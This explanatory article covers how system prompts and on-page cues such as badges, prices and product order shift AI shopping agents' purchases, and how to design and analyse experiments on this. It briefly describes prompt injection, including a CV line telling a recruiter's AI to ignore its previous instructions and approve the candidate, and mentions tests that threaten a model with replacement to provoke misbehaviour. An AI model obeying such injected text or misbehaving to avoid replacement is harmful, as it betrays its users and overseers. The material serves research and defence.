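# How prompts and surrounding cues change the decisions of AI agents

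## What an agent reads before it acts

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads, chooses an action and sees the result until it stops. People use agents to write software, book flights and shop. The operator, who deploys the agent, writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the agent reads before the user's request. While working, the agent also reads content that neither the operator nor the user wrote, such as prices, star ratings, discount badges and messages from other agents. In experiments, both the wording of the instructions and the content of the page changed what shopping agents bought. Anyone who writes a prompt therefore has to find wording that leads to the choice the user would want, and then check whether that wording or something on the page caused the choice.

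The request "Buy headphones for Sarah" is a bare instruction, meaning that it names the task but gives no preferences, values or method. It has almost no instruction specificity, which is how much of the goal, constraints, method and stopping point a prompt spells out. The request includes no budget and no indication of whether Sarah wants the headphones for calls or music. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents a similar task, "Buy headphones", on a replica of Amazon. In some runs, the prompt also included what a user named Sarah valued.

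### The loop and the text inside it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs. A shopping agent works in the same basic way. A program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If that text is a tool call, such as a request to open a page, the program carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing back. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call.

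Between calls the model itself keeps nothing. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, call this statelessness. Codex deals with it by resending the conversation each time, so that the old prompt forms the exact beginning of the new one. Whatever the agent has to go on at step nine must be in the text it receives at step nine. For Sarah's headphones, that text might contain:

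- **The system prompt**, for instance "You are a shopping assistant. Never spend more than $200 without asking."
- **Descriptions of the tools**, such as clicking, scrolling and typing.
- **The user's request**, "Buy headphones for Sarah".
- **The history**: earlier actions and their results, often with the agent's own reasoning and notes.
- **The current observation**, usually the page now open in the browser.

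Codex labels each item in its opening prompt with a role. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The context window limits the length of the conversation. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far, and the agent continues from that list.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a system that alters web pages before they reach an agent. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* includes the full context from a run in which the agent had to choose between two pairs of headphones, open in two browser tabs, and add the better one to the cart. The agent began on the page of a Bluetooth headset priced at $38.99, with a 70% rating from two reviews. It wrote out some reasoning, then recorded the headset's details in a memory entry, including that it was a final sale and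 could not be returned. It then switched to the other tab, which held a noise-cancelling pair.

The experimenters had put that line on the page. By the next step, the agent could no longer see the headset's page, but the line was still in its context as part of its own notes. So a phrase the agent reads once can affect every later step, and someone who inspects only the last page before the purchase would miss it.

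An agent can also miss some of what is on the site. In the same system, the agent received only the HTML elements visible in the browser window, without images, and had to scroll for the rest. It would miss a review at the bottom of the page if it did not scroll. Other agents work from screenshots, so they receive a red discount label as part of an image rather than as text.

### A distribution over actions

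The model does not look up one correct next action. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the text and the program draws from them. Write *p* for the prompt (system prompt and request together), *oₜ* for the observation at step *t*, and *hₜ* for the history, meaning all earlier observations and actions. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each possible action *a*, and the action it takes is a draw from that distribution:

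*aₜ* ~ π(*a* | *p*, *hₜ*, *oₜ*)

This notation is close to that of Cherep and colleagues, who add a function *I* that edits the page, so the agent reads *I*(*oₜ*) instead of *oₜ*. A user who adds "she is on a tight budget" changes *p*, while a shop that adds a badge applies an *I*. The probabilities are conditioned on both *p* and *I*(*oₜ*), so a change to either can shift them. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), for example, preselecting a product or adding a social cue shifted the choices of all six models tested.

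A purchase takes several steps, and their probabilities multiply. If the site always responds in the same way to the same click, the probability of a whole run is

P(*a₁*, …, *aₙ*) = π(*a₁* | *p*, *h₁*, *o₁*) × … × π(*aₙ* | *p*, *hₙ*, *oₙ*)

An agent's early steps also determine what it sees later. If it starts by filtering for discounted headphones, it may never see a full-price pair, however well it compares the discounted ones.

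The agent's action is a random draw, so if it buys the noise-cancelling pair with probability 0.6, a user who runs it once will learn almost nothing about that probability. Researchers therefore repeat the task and report the choice share, the percentage of runs in which the agent picks a given option. They give differences between shares in percentage points, so a change from 50% to 60% is 10 points.

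The way the program draws each token also affects the agent's choice. A setting called temperature raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a single token settles the choice and the model puts the two headphones at 60 to 40. At a temperature of 1, the agent picks the first 60% of the time. At 0.1, which Cherep and colleagues used wherever a model allowed it, that rises to about 98%. This is only a rough guide because real choices come after many tokens of reasoning, but an agent at low temperature can seem far more decided than its underlying probabilities suggest. The agents in *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) go further and always choose the option with the highest probability. If such an agent is choosing between two products, a badge that lowers one product's probability from 90% to 60% doesn't change what it buys, but a badge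 that lowers it from 51% to 49% does.

Perrier and Bennett conclude that it is a mistake to treat such a system as an agent with stable traits, because of this randomness and because models are sensitive to small changes in wording. Their position paper contains no new experiments, and one can use the word "agent" without accepting their whole argument. But their caution still applies to a sentence like "this agent prefers cheap headphones", which is shorthand for a claim about π under one prompt and one set of pages.

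### Instructions, cues, nudges and injections

The formula treats all text alike, but people who write prompts need to distinguish text by who wrote it and what it is for.

| Term | Meaning | In Sarah's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Text from someone entitled to direct the agent: the operator or the user | "Buy headphones for Sarah" |
| Cue | Anything the agent meets while working that may sway its choice without being an instruction | The price, the star rating, which pair comes first |
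| Nudge | A cue that steers choice while leaving every option open and the incentives nearly unchanged | "This product is a best seller!" |
| Prompt injection | Hostile instructions hidden in content that the agent reads | Invisible text in a product description that orders the agent to buy that pair |

The idea of a nudge comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who in 2008 coined the term "choice architecture" for the deliberate design of the setting in which people decide. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates their definition of a nudge as any part of that design that shifts behaviour without removing options or altering incentives. Researchers on agents often use the word more loosely. The ten "nudges" of Cherep and colleagues include "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which alters the incentives, and the final-sale notice, which a sensible buyer should consider. A markdown from $107.99 to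 $89.99 is also a real change in price, and the nudge is only the red label that draws attention to it.

The line between cue and instruction is also blurred. One of the ten texts ends in "Buy now!", which is grammatically a command, but it addresses any shopper and isn't disguised as an order from the agent's own user. Prompt injection uses text that is disguised as such an order. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. David C argues that it may never be possible to fully prevent such attacks, because a language model has no built-in separation between data and instructions and only predicts the next token.

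Developers try to train models to separate instructions from information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives each instruction an authority level and determines which one applies when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. An early version of the Model Spec, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to treat any instructions inside web pages, files and tool outputs as information by default. That rule applies directly to the hidden order to buy a certain pair. It helps much less against "This product is a best seller!", which is already information, so an agent that follows the rule perfectly may still act on it.

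### Finishing the task and choosing well

Most tests of agents have measured only whether the agent completes its task, not how well it chooses among acceptable options. In the headphones trial, the agent shopping for Sarah chose between two products that Cherep and colleagues had matched for similar price and rating, so that neither was an obvious mistake. A run ended as soon as the agent put either product in the cart. An agent that always bought whichever product carried a badge would therefore have had a perfect completion rate.

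A bare instruction leaves this second matter almost entirely to the agent. OpenAI expects its models to fill in missing details when they work as agents, and in October 2026 its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asked for judgment in situations that the instructions do not address. According to Gebreegziabher and colleagues, agents fill in what is missing from preferences that the model absorbed in training and from guesses based on earlier interactions. A user can leave less to the agent by stating a preference or a value. A preference is a concrete wish that maps directly to an action, such as "vegan only". A value is a general aim, such as frugality or tradition, that the agent has to interpret before using it to make a choice.

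If the user has stated such a wish, choosing well means at least acting on it. If not, a fair minimum is that the choice should not depend on details the user would consider irrelevant. Researchers attach a badge to one product or the other regardless of merit, so a change in choice share shows that the badge had an effect. It does not show that the agent reasoned badly, because the agent had no way of knowing that the badge was arbitrary, and in a real shop a "best seller" badge may be a sign of quality. There is a stronger case for calling the response an error when the choice follows the order in which the agent viewed the products, since order has no bearing on how the headphones sound.

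### Prompts as frames

None of this explains why a particular change of wording moves a choice in a particular direction. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues propose an explanation from cognitive semantics, the branch of linguistics that studies how phrasing shapes interpretation. They argue that a prompt can activate a frame, which sets the criterion of judgment. "Find Sarah a bargain", for example, makes price the criterion. A prompt can also make some information more salient, as "read the reviews first" would. Or it can change the construal of the task, meaning the sort of problem it appears to be, so that "compare three pairs" leads to a different procedure from "buy a pair". The shopping examples are only illustrations, and the experiments used standard language tests and three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

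In a test of framing, each model read pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Only one line of the prompt varied. A neutral version asked for the relation, and three others told the model to focus on support, on contradiction or on what remained undetermined. The answer changed at least once for 24% of the pairs with Qwen3-4B, the most consistent model, and for 57% with SmolLM2-1.7B, the least consistent. Most changes were toward the answer the prompt emphasized. Qwen3-4B identified 97% of the real contradictions when told to focus on contradiction, up from 81%.

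That could mean that the model identified contradictions it had missed before, or that it became more likely to answer "contradiction" whether or not that was correct. The published figures allow a rough check, because the three relations were about equally common in the sample. The contradiction prompt raised the share of pairs that Qwen3-4B labeled "contradiction" by 8 percentage points, and correct answers account for about 5.4 of those points. The prompt about undetermined cases raised the share labeled "neutral" by 16.2 points, of which only about 2.6 were correct, and the model's overall accuracy fell from 86% to 75%. The contradiction prompt therefore seems to have helped the model identify contradictions, while the other prompt seems mostly to have made it answer "neutral" on weaker grounds.

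The evidence for the other two ideas is weaker. When Kim and colleagues told models to pick out the relevant evidence before judging a factual claim, Mistral-7B chose slightly better evidence, but Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, chose slightly worse evidence. Prompts that recast a question as a comparison, or as a search for a linking fact, barely changed the combined score for answers and supporting facts. Framing also failed in one case, when Mistral-7B was told to focus on support and found it less often than before.

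The account helps predict which way a prompt that names a criterion will push a model's answers, and it gives a reason to measure that direction separately from accuracy. It is weaker as an explanation, because the researchers inferred what was salient from the answers and did not look inside the models. They also wrote only one version of each prompt, and they acknowledge that without paraphrases they cannot separate the effect of a frame from the effect of its exact words. They left tool use for future work, so the experiments did not test agents that carry out the shopping themselves.

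A shopping page adds its own frames. In the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, one agent was told that Sarah valued frugality and chose a pair marked down from $107.99 to $89.99 as a good option "considering the discount". The prompt had made price matter, and the markdown offered a quick way to satisfy that concern, although a frugal buyer might well have wanted a $40 pair. Frames and salience describe the influence of both the prompt and the markdown well enough, but the account has no rule for which prevails when they conflict.

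## How to test a prompt separately from its surroundings

The agent that shopped for a frugal Sarah chose headphones marked down to $89.99. Either the word "frugality" or the red discount label could have caused that choice, and one run can't show which. To find out, an experimenter has to run the task with and without each of them, in every combination, and compare how often the agent chooses each option. This is a factorial design, and each combination of a prompt and a cue is a cell. The experimenter chooses a decision, fixes the options, pairs every prompt with every cue, randomizes the options' positions, swaps which option carries the cue, runs many fresh sessions and analyzes the results.

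### Setting up the runs

A test should measure a decision that the agent has to make in every run and that leaves a clear record, such as which of two pairs of headphones ends up in the cart. The experimenter should choose that decision before seeing any results. This prevents a mistake that *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) calls circular analysis. Suppose a team writes a scenario that threatens a model with replacement, sees no misbehaviour, and rewrites the scenario until some appears. When the team then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the team stopped at a version that happened to produce misbehaviour with the threat in place. Adjusting a shop page until a badge seems to work has the same flaw. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and tested each rewrite on randomly drawn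 versions of the scenario.

To measure only how a prompt changes an agent's comparison of options, the options have to stay the same in every condition. On the replica shop that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built, a language model re-ranked the listings for each search query. When its prompt stated a preference, GPT-4o began by searching for "discount headphones", so it may have seen a different page from an agent that searched for "headphones". Any resulting difference in choice would still be an effect of the prompt, but part of it could come from the different listings. The experimenter can prevent this by opening the same two product pages in every run, as Cherep and colleagues did.

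An experiment that crosses prompts with cues also needs to test each prompt without a cue. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) compared cues that present a purchase as a pleasure with cues that present it as practical. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product under the pleasure cues as under the practical ones. Most of that gap came from the practical cues, which moved models away from the premium product. In the neutral condition, the models already leaned toward the premium product, and their rate of choosing it was 2.8 times closer to the pleasure rate than to the practical one. Without that condition, it would have been easy to attribute the gap to the pleasure cues.

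The prompts need a control too, because a budget prompt is longer than a bare instruction as well as different in meaning. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) addresses a similar problem. It compares agents given the same briefs with and without 30 rounds of interaction, and adds a condition in which agents get the same briefs and are allowed the same number of model calls but write alone. This keeps the effects of extra text and time from being mistaken for a partner's influence. The equivalent control for the budget prompt is a bare instruction plus an irrelevant sentence, such as one about where Sarah lives, that makes the two prompts equally long.

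Randomizing positions guards against agents that favour a certain place on the page or in the sequence. In tests by Cherep and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first, while the nudges changed its choices by less than a point. If the badge had always been on the first product, the effect of position would have looked like an effect of the badge.

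Counterbalancing means swapping which option carries the cue, so that a preference for one product doesn't bias the result. Suppose an agent chooses product A over product B 70% of the time and ignores badges. If the badge is on A in half the runs and on B in the other half, the agent chooses the product with the badge (70 + 30) / 2 = 50% of the time. Any departure from 50% then suggests that the badge affected the choice. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* used this design for six kinds of groceries. In the runs without a nudge, the researchers still picked a target product at random, and agents chose it about half the time, as expected.

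Each run should start in a new session with an empty history, or the agent may carry over notes from its last purchase. The experimenter should also run the combinations of prompt and surroundings in random order, instead of finishing one prompt before starting the next, because providers update their models. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a preview and again after its official release, and found that its preference had switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. If that update had come between the bare-instruction runs and the budget runs, the switch would have looked like an effect of the prompt.

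None of this makes a test realistic. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the Claude 4.5 models often remarked unprompted in their reasoning that they were in a test. The grocery experiment sent its agents to a web address that means "this computer", which no real supermarket has. An agent that recognizes a test may behave differently in a real shop, and randomization cannot correct for that.

### A worked example

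The numbers in this example are invented. Two pairs of headphones are for sale, and in each run the experimenter picks one as the target. In the badge cells, the target has a "best seller" badge. The bare instruction is "Buy headphones for Sarah", and the budget prompt adds that she is on a tight budget. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent buys the target.

| Prompt | No badge | Badge | Effect of the badge |
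|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Budget prompt | 50% | 60% | +10 points |

Adding the budget reduces the effect of the badge from 30 points to 10. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 10 − 30 = −20 points.

Counterbalancing makes both no-badge shares 50% whether or not the budget prompt led the agent to choose the cheaper pair. To find out whether it did, the experimenter has to group the same runs by product instead of by target.

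### How many runs it takes

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 80% power requires a true effect 2.8 times as large as its standard error, which is the typical chance error in the estimate. With *n* independent runs per cell and shares near 50%, each share has a variance of about 0.25/*n*. Variances add when one subtracts two shares, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/*n*). For 50% against 60%:

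0.10 = 2.8 × √(0.5/*n*), so *n* = 0.5 × (2.8/0.10)² = 392

Detecting a 10-point difference between two cells takes 392 runs per cell, or 784 in total. An interaction combines four shares, so its standard error is √(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of runs per cell. Detecting a 10-point interaction therefore takes (2.8/0.10)² = 784 runs per cell, twice as many, or 3,136 in total across the four cells.

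Detecting the 20-point interaction in the example requires only 196 runs per cell. But an experimenter who planned only to detect the badge's 30-point effect under the bare instruction might use 44 per cell, which is far too few for the interaction. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, explains that a psychology experiment testing whether a condition removes an effect needs at least twice as many subjects per cell as the study that found the effect. With the same number per cell, power drops from 80% to 51%. If the condition removes only 70% of the effect, the experiment needs four times as many subjects per cell as the original study.

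Suppose the experimenter runs 50 sessions per cell and gets exactly the shares in the table. The badge's effect is statistically significant under the bare instruction but not under the budget prompt. To find out whether the budget prompt changed the badge's effect, the experimenter has to test the difference between the two effects, called the interaction. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −46 to +6 points, so the data are compatible with no change, and the experimenter can't conclude that the budget prompt made the badge stop working.

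The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a more demanding rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The factor of 16 is relative to the sample needed to estimate the average effect, and it assumes the interaction is half as large as that effect. When the two are equal, as in the worked example where both are 20 points, the factor is four. Gelman also calculates that if a study has only 10% power to detect an interaction, the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times the true value. A large interaction found in a small test is therefore probably exaggerated, even if the effect is real.

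### Two models of the choice

With more prompts and cues, experimenters usually fit a regression. The linear probability model treats the probability of choosing the target as a sum:

P(target) = *b₀* + *b₁* × badge + *b₂* × budget + *b₃* × badge × budget

Here "badge" and "budget" equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. In the example, *b₀* is 0.50, *b₁* is 0.30, *b₂* is 0 and *b₃*, the interaction, is −0.20. The coefficients can be read directly as percentage points. The model's weakness is that the sum can fall below 0 or above 1.

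The conditional logit avoids this. It gives each option *j* a utility *Uⱼ*, a score that adds up the contributions of price, rating, position and badges, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(*j*) = exp(*Uⱼ*) / (exp(*U₁*) + … + exp(*Uₖ*))

A badge with coefficient β adds β to the utility of its product. If the product had a share *p* before, its new share is:

*p′* = *p* × exp(β) / (1 − *p* + *p* × exp(β))

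Allouah and colleagues fitted this model to choices among eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, the badge "Overall Pick" had a coefficient of 1.060, which multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by exp(1.060), or about 2.89. A product with a 10% share would therefore rise to 0.289 / (0.9 + 0.289), or 24.3%. The badge would raise a 50% share to 74% and a 90% share to 96%.

The two models can disagree because the same coefficient can correspond to a change of 6, 14 or 24 percentage points. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen) because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, although the first is a much larger relative change. For a shopper, percentage points have the advantage of showing what share of purchases changes.

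The disagreement between the two models matters most for interactions. A hypothetical badge that always multiplies the odds by four raises a share from 50% to 80%. Under a budget prompt, the agent picks the cheaper pair 90% of the time without the badge. Putting the badge on the cheaper pair raises that pair's share to 97%, and putting it on the more expensive pair raises that pair's share from 10% to 31%. Averaged over both placements, the badged pair's share rises from 50% to 64%. The badge's effect has fallen from 30 points to 14, but its logit coefficient is unchanged. The prompt gave the agent a strong reason to prefer one pair and did not change its response to the badge. An experimenter who wants to know how the prompt worked, as well as how many purchases it protected, should fit both models and let the effect of price differ between prompts.

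In practice, the linear and logit models often agree. Cherep and colleagues relied on the linear model, and the effects from their logit check correlated with the linear estimates at about 0.93. The logit has trouble when every agent in a cell makes the same choice, because the odds become infinite. That happened with both Claude models in the grocery experiment, where the researchers used a Bayesian version that starts from a mild assumption against extreme coefficients and relied on the ends of the intervals instead of the point estimates.

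### Repeated runs on the same products

The sample sizes above assume independent runs. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), repeated answers to one prompt in fresh sessions may be independent draws from a model's distribution, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. Testing one pair of headphones 390 times gives a precise estimate for that pair, but it provides little evidence about other headphones or other kinds of products, such as milk.

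Suppose the badge's effect varies across product pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points. An average over eight pairs then has a standard error of at least 15/√8, or 5.3 points, however often the agent sees each pair. With 50 pairs, the minimum falls to 2.1 points. After a certain number of runs, adding new products therefore reduces the error more than repeating the same ones, especially at a low temperature, where repeated runs are nearly identical.

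*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) reports that treating correlated runs as independent can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more. Two common remedies are cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for correlation among runs that share a product, and crossed random-effects models, which estimate how much results vary across products and across sessions. Cherep and colleagues combined 50 product pairs, ten nudge texts and three conditions (no nudge, first product nudged, second product nudged) into 1,500 configurations. Since the nudge text never appears in the no-nudge condition, its 500 configurations are only 50 distinct pairs, each shown to the agent ten times. The researchers clustered their errors by nudge text and product category.

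When agents talk to each other, their results also become dependent on one another. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* put eight agents in each replica of its experiment. Eight replicas contain 64 agents, but if the agents influence one another, the safe sample size is eight, the number of replicas.

### When a cue only breaks a tie

Whether a badge effect of 30 points is alarming depends on what else separates the two pairs. If price and rating are the same, the agent still has to choose one, and a badge that carries even a little information is a sensible tie-breaker. An agent could choose the badged pair in every such run and still give it up to save a dollar, so even a 100% choice share wouldn't show that the badge outweighs anything Sarah cares about.

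The results of Cherep and colleagues suggest that a nudge's effect depends heavily on how else the options differ. On pairs with equal ratings but different prices, nudges moved the choices of OpenAI's o3 by 18.7 points. When the researchers made the prices of those same pairs equal too, the effect rose to 48.4 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 21.7 to 53.3 points. The nudges were the same in both tests, but the second test removed the price difference, which had been the main competing influence.

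The solution is to test the cue against a difference that matters, such as price. An experimenter can put the badge on a product that costs 5% more, then 10%, then 20%, and look for the gap at which the agent stops following the badge. A conditional logit model can estimate a similar trade-off. In the model that Allouah and colleagues fitted for Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient was 1.060 for the "Overall Pick" badge and −1.623 for the logarithm of price, so the badge offset a price increase of about 92% (exp(1.060/1.623) = 1.92). This is evidence that the badge outweighed a substantial price difference, but the exact figure is uncertain because fewer than 2% of the study's random price changes were increases that large.

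The study also included tests with one right answer. In one test, eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less, and GPT-4.1 still bought a more expensive one 9.3% of the time. A badge on one of the more expensive listings would be a good addition. Because the products are the same, the badge couldn't indicate a better one, so any extra purchases it caused would be mistakes.

### What to measure

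The final choice is the outcome closest to what the user wants, and it needs little interpretation, but the experimenter must decide how to handle runs that end without one. Gebreegziabher and colleagues excluded runs that failed to reach the final page and kept 427, about 76% of the total. If a discount label helps an agent finish, excluding the failures leaves different kinds of runs in the conditions with and without the label, so randomization no longer makes them comparable. Counting "no purchase" as a separate outcome avoids this problem.

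The number of steps is a rough measure of how much the agent explored. In the same study, runs with promotional labels took about half as many steps as runs without them. But the labels appeared on only six of the 14 tasks, and some tasks are shorter than others. The researchers controlled for the type of task, which is weaker than running every task with and without the labels. A short run is also ambiguous, since the agent may have stopped after finding the right pair.

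Comparing sequences of actions can show that an agent changed its method even when it made the same purchase. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measures the similarity of two sequences by counting the fewest edits that turn one list of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from one. "Search, open, open, add" and "search, filter, open, add" differ by one edit in four, so their similarity is 0.75. Six models each repeated 19 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs, and the average similarity was 0.87. The inputs the agents gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, scoring 0.69 on a separate measure of overlap. The final messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

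Identical prompts already produce different sequences of tool calls, so a new prompt has changed the agent's method only if runs under different prompts are less alike than repeated runs under one prompt. Comparing tool names alone can also miss the most important difference. Yagubyan found that variation in the details did not predict failure on those tasks, but in a shop the details include which product the agent clicks on, so an agent could buy different headphones in two runs that have a similarity of 1.

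The reasons an agent gives for its decision are hard to rely on. Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read the agents' reasoning and name the deciding factors, and it often answered "other". They warn that the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and they put more trust in the randomized trials. Experimenters can still use the stated reasons to form hypotheses. If agents keep writing that a badge signals quality, the experimenter can add a condition with a note on the page that the shop assigns badges at random.

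### A fair human baseline

Researchers often test people as well, to see whether agents are unusually easy to sway. The comparison is fair only if people get the same options, cues, instructions, visible information and random placement as the agents, and if researchers analyze both sets of choices in the same way.

Cherep and colleagues met most of these conditions. They had 30 people make 50 choices each, with the same product pairs and nudges, and the nudges moved people's choices by 9.9 points. But people saw only the original pairs, which differed in price and rating. Their 9.9 points aren't comparable with o3's 48.4, which was measured when o3 had almost no other reason to choose. On the original pairs, o3's choices moved by 7.7 points, and nine of the 17 models moved less than the people did. Small differences between the models and the people mean little here, because an estimate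 from 30 people is imprecise.

The grocery experiment took its materials and procedure from a 2021 study of human shoppers, and its agents responded more strongly than those shoppers had. But the researchers translated the materials from German and did not run a new human group, so the direction of the effects is easier to compare than their size. Allouah and colleagues say their own comparisons with earlier human studies are not like for like.

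Even when the materials are identical, a sample of 30 people contains 30 shoppers with different tastes, while 1,500 runs of one model are closer to one shopper choosing 1,500 times. A narrow confidence interval around the model's average therefore applies only to that model and those products. A claim about agents in general requires testing many models, just as a claim about people requires testing many people.

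## How page cues move an agent's choices, and whether an instruction can cancel them

Two sets of randomized experiments from 2025 estimate in detail how much badges, ratings, prices and positions change what a shopping agent buys. Cherep and colleagues had agents compare two products at a time, and Allouah and colleagues had them choose from a grid of eight. Allouah and colleagues also tried telling the agents to ignore the cue, which had little effect on two of their three models. Adding one sentence about what the user cared about had a much larger effect, although some of the bias remained.

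### Two products at a time

Cherep and colleagues' system, ABxLab, used 50 pairs of products. The two products in each pair came from the same category, their ratings were at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale, and the more expensive one cost at most 50% more. The researchers dropped products whose titles already contained phrases such as "top-rated". The nudge was a line of text below the product's title, and its ten versions covered expert recommendations, popularity, scarcity, special offers and drawbacks. For the two versions that described a drawback, such as the existence of a newer model, choosing the other product counted as following the nudge.

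Each of the 17 models went through 1,500 configurations in three rounds. The first round used the original pairs, the second used new pairs with equal ratings, and the third used those new pairs after the system had also made their prices equal. The three rounds total 76,500 runs, and smaller follow-up tests bring the total above 80,000. The table gives the effects for five of the models in percentage points. A positive number means the feature made the agent more likely to choose the product.

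| | Higher rated (original pairs) | Cheaper (original → equal ratings) | Nudged (original → equal ratings and prices) | Viewed first (original → equal ratings and prices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 → 20.4 | 37.2 → 55.9 | −9.2 → −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 → 75.1 | 31.2 → 55.8 | −2.0 → −47.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 → 75.5 | 13.4 → 53.3 | 16.7 → −5.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 → 93.2 | 1.4 → 9.7 | 5.2 → −12.8 |
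| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 → 1.3 | 0.5 → 0.0 | 88.8 → 92.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 → not tested | 9.9 → not tested | 4.0 → not tested |

On the original pairs, the rating usually mattered most. For 14 of the 17 models, the better-rated product gained between 34 and 81 points. Preferring a better rating is reasonable, but the paired ratings never differed by more than 10 points, and some came from very few customers. Cherep and colleagues also cite research on human shoppers that found ratings are often a poor guide to a product's measured quality.

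When ratings were equal, many models chose mainly by price. Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30 points to 93, though the new products could account for part of that change. When the system also made the prices equal, the products that had been cheaper lost their advantage, so the agents had been responding to the price itself and not to something that goes with a low price. With both equal, nudges had their largest effects, up to 62 points for GPT-4o, and the effects were statistically significant for 14 models.

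Cherep and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which an agent looks at ratings, then at price, and at nudges only if neither decides the choice. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that price keeps the same weight but, as in the logit model, moves a choice less when a large rating advantage has already made that choice nearly certain. A follow-up that varied the size of the price gap gives better evidence for a rule of thumb. Once one product was clearly cheaper, widening the gap had only a modest further effect. But the hierarchy was hard to see in the agents' written reasoning.

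When ratings and prices were equal, the order in which agents viewed the two products significantly affected 13 models, and all of them except GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the second product. The wording of the task may partly explain this. It told agents to avoid "redundant or unnecessary actions", and an agent viewing the second product can add it immediately but has to switch tabs to buy the first. Nobody tested this explanation. If it is right, some of the apparent bias toward the last product comes from agents following the prompt when they have no other reason to choose.

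The wording of a nudge also mattered. A line calling the product a top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, had the largest average effect in every round, ahead of "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and "This product is a best seller!" On the original pairs, agents responded to the "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" offer almost as strongly for durable goods (37 points) as for consumables (42 points), even though a free second item is more useful with cheese than with a mirror.

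People saw only the original pairs, so their results are best compared with the agents' results on those pairs. There, Claude Sonnet 4 responded to nudges almost four times as strongly as people did, but more than half of the models responded less strongly than people. The paper's conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure holds better for ratings, where the effect on people was small and not statistically significant.

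Cherep and colleagues also ran a small check in which six models chose from 20 sets of three products. Having the best rating gained a product 74 to 98 points and being nudged gained it 5 to 25, so the nudge effects were not limited to choices between two options. But the ratings had such a strong effect that a nudge could change few of the choices.

### Eight products in a grid

ACES, a simulated shop built by Allouah and colleagues, displays eight products in two rows of four, using Amazon listings from categories such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to choose something good for "a typical person". For each category, the researchers generated 500 pages, shuffling the products' positions, assigning badges at random and altering prices, ratings and review counts. The agent cannot open product pages, so ACES measures how it chooses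 from the products displayed but not how it searches beforehand.

An "Overall Pick" badge would raise a product's 10% share to 19.9% with GPT-4.1, 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to about 8% or 9%. Sellers could still gain from paying for an advertisement, because it can move their product to a better place on the page.

Models differ in which spots on the page they favor and how strongly. The next table shows the share of purchases each spot in the top row would get if all eight products were identical, calculated from the published coefficients. An agent with no position bias would choose each spot 12.5% of the time.

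| Model | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Whole top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% | 58.5% |

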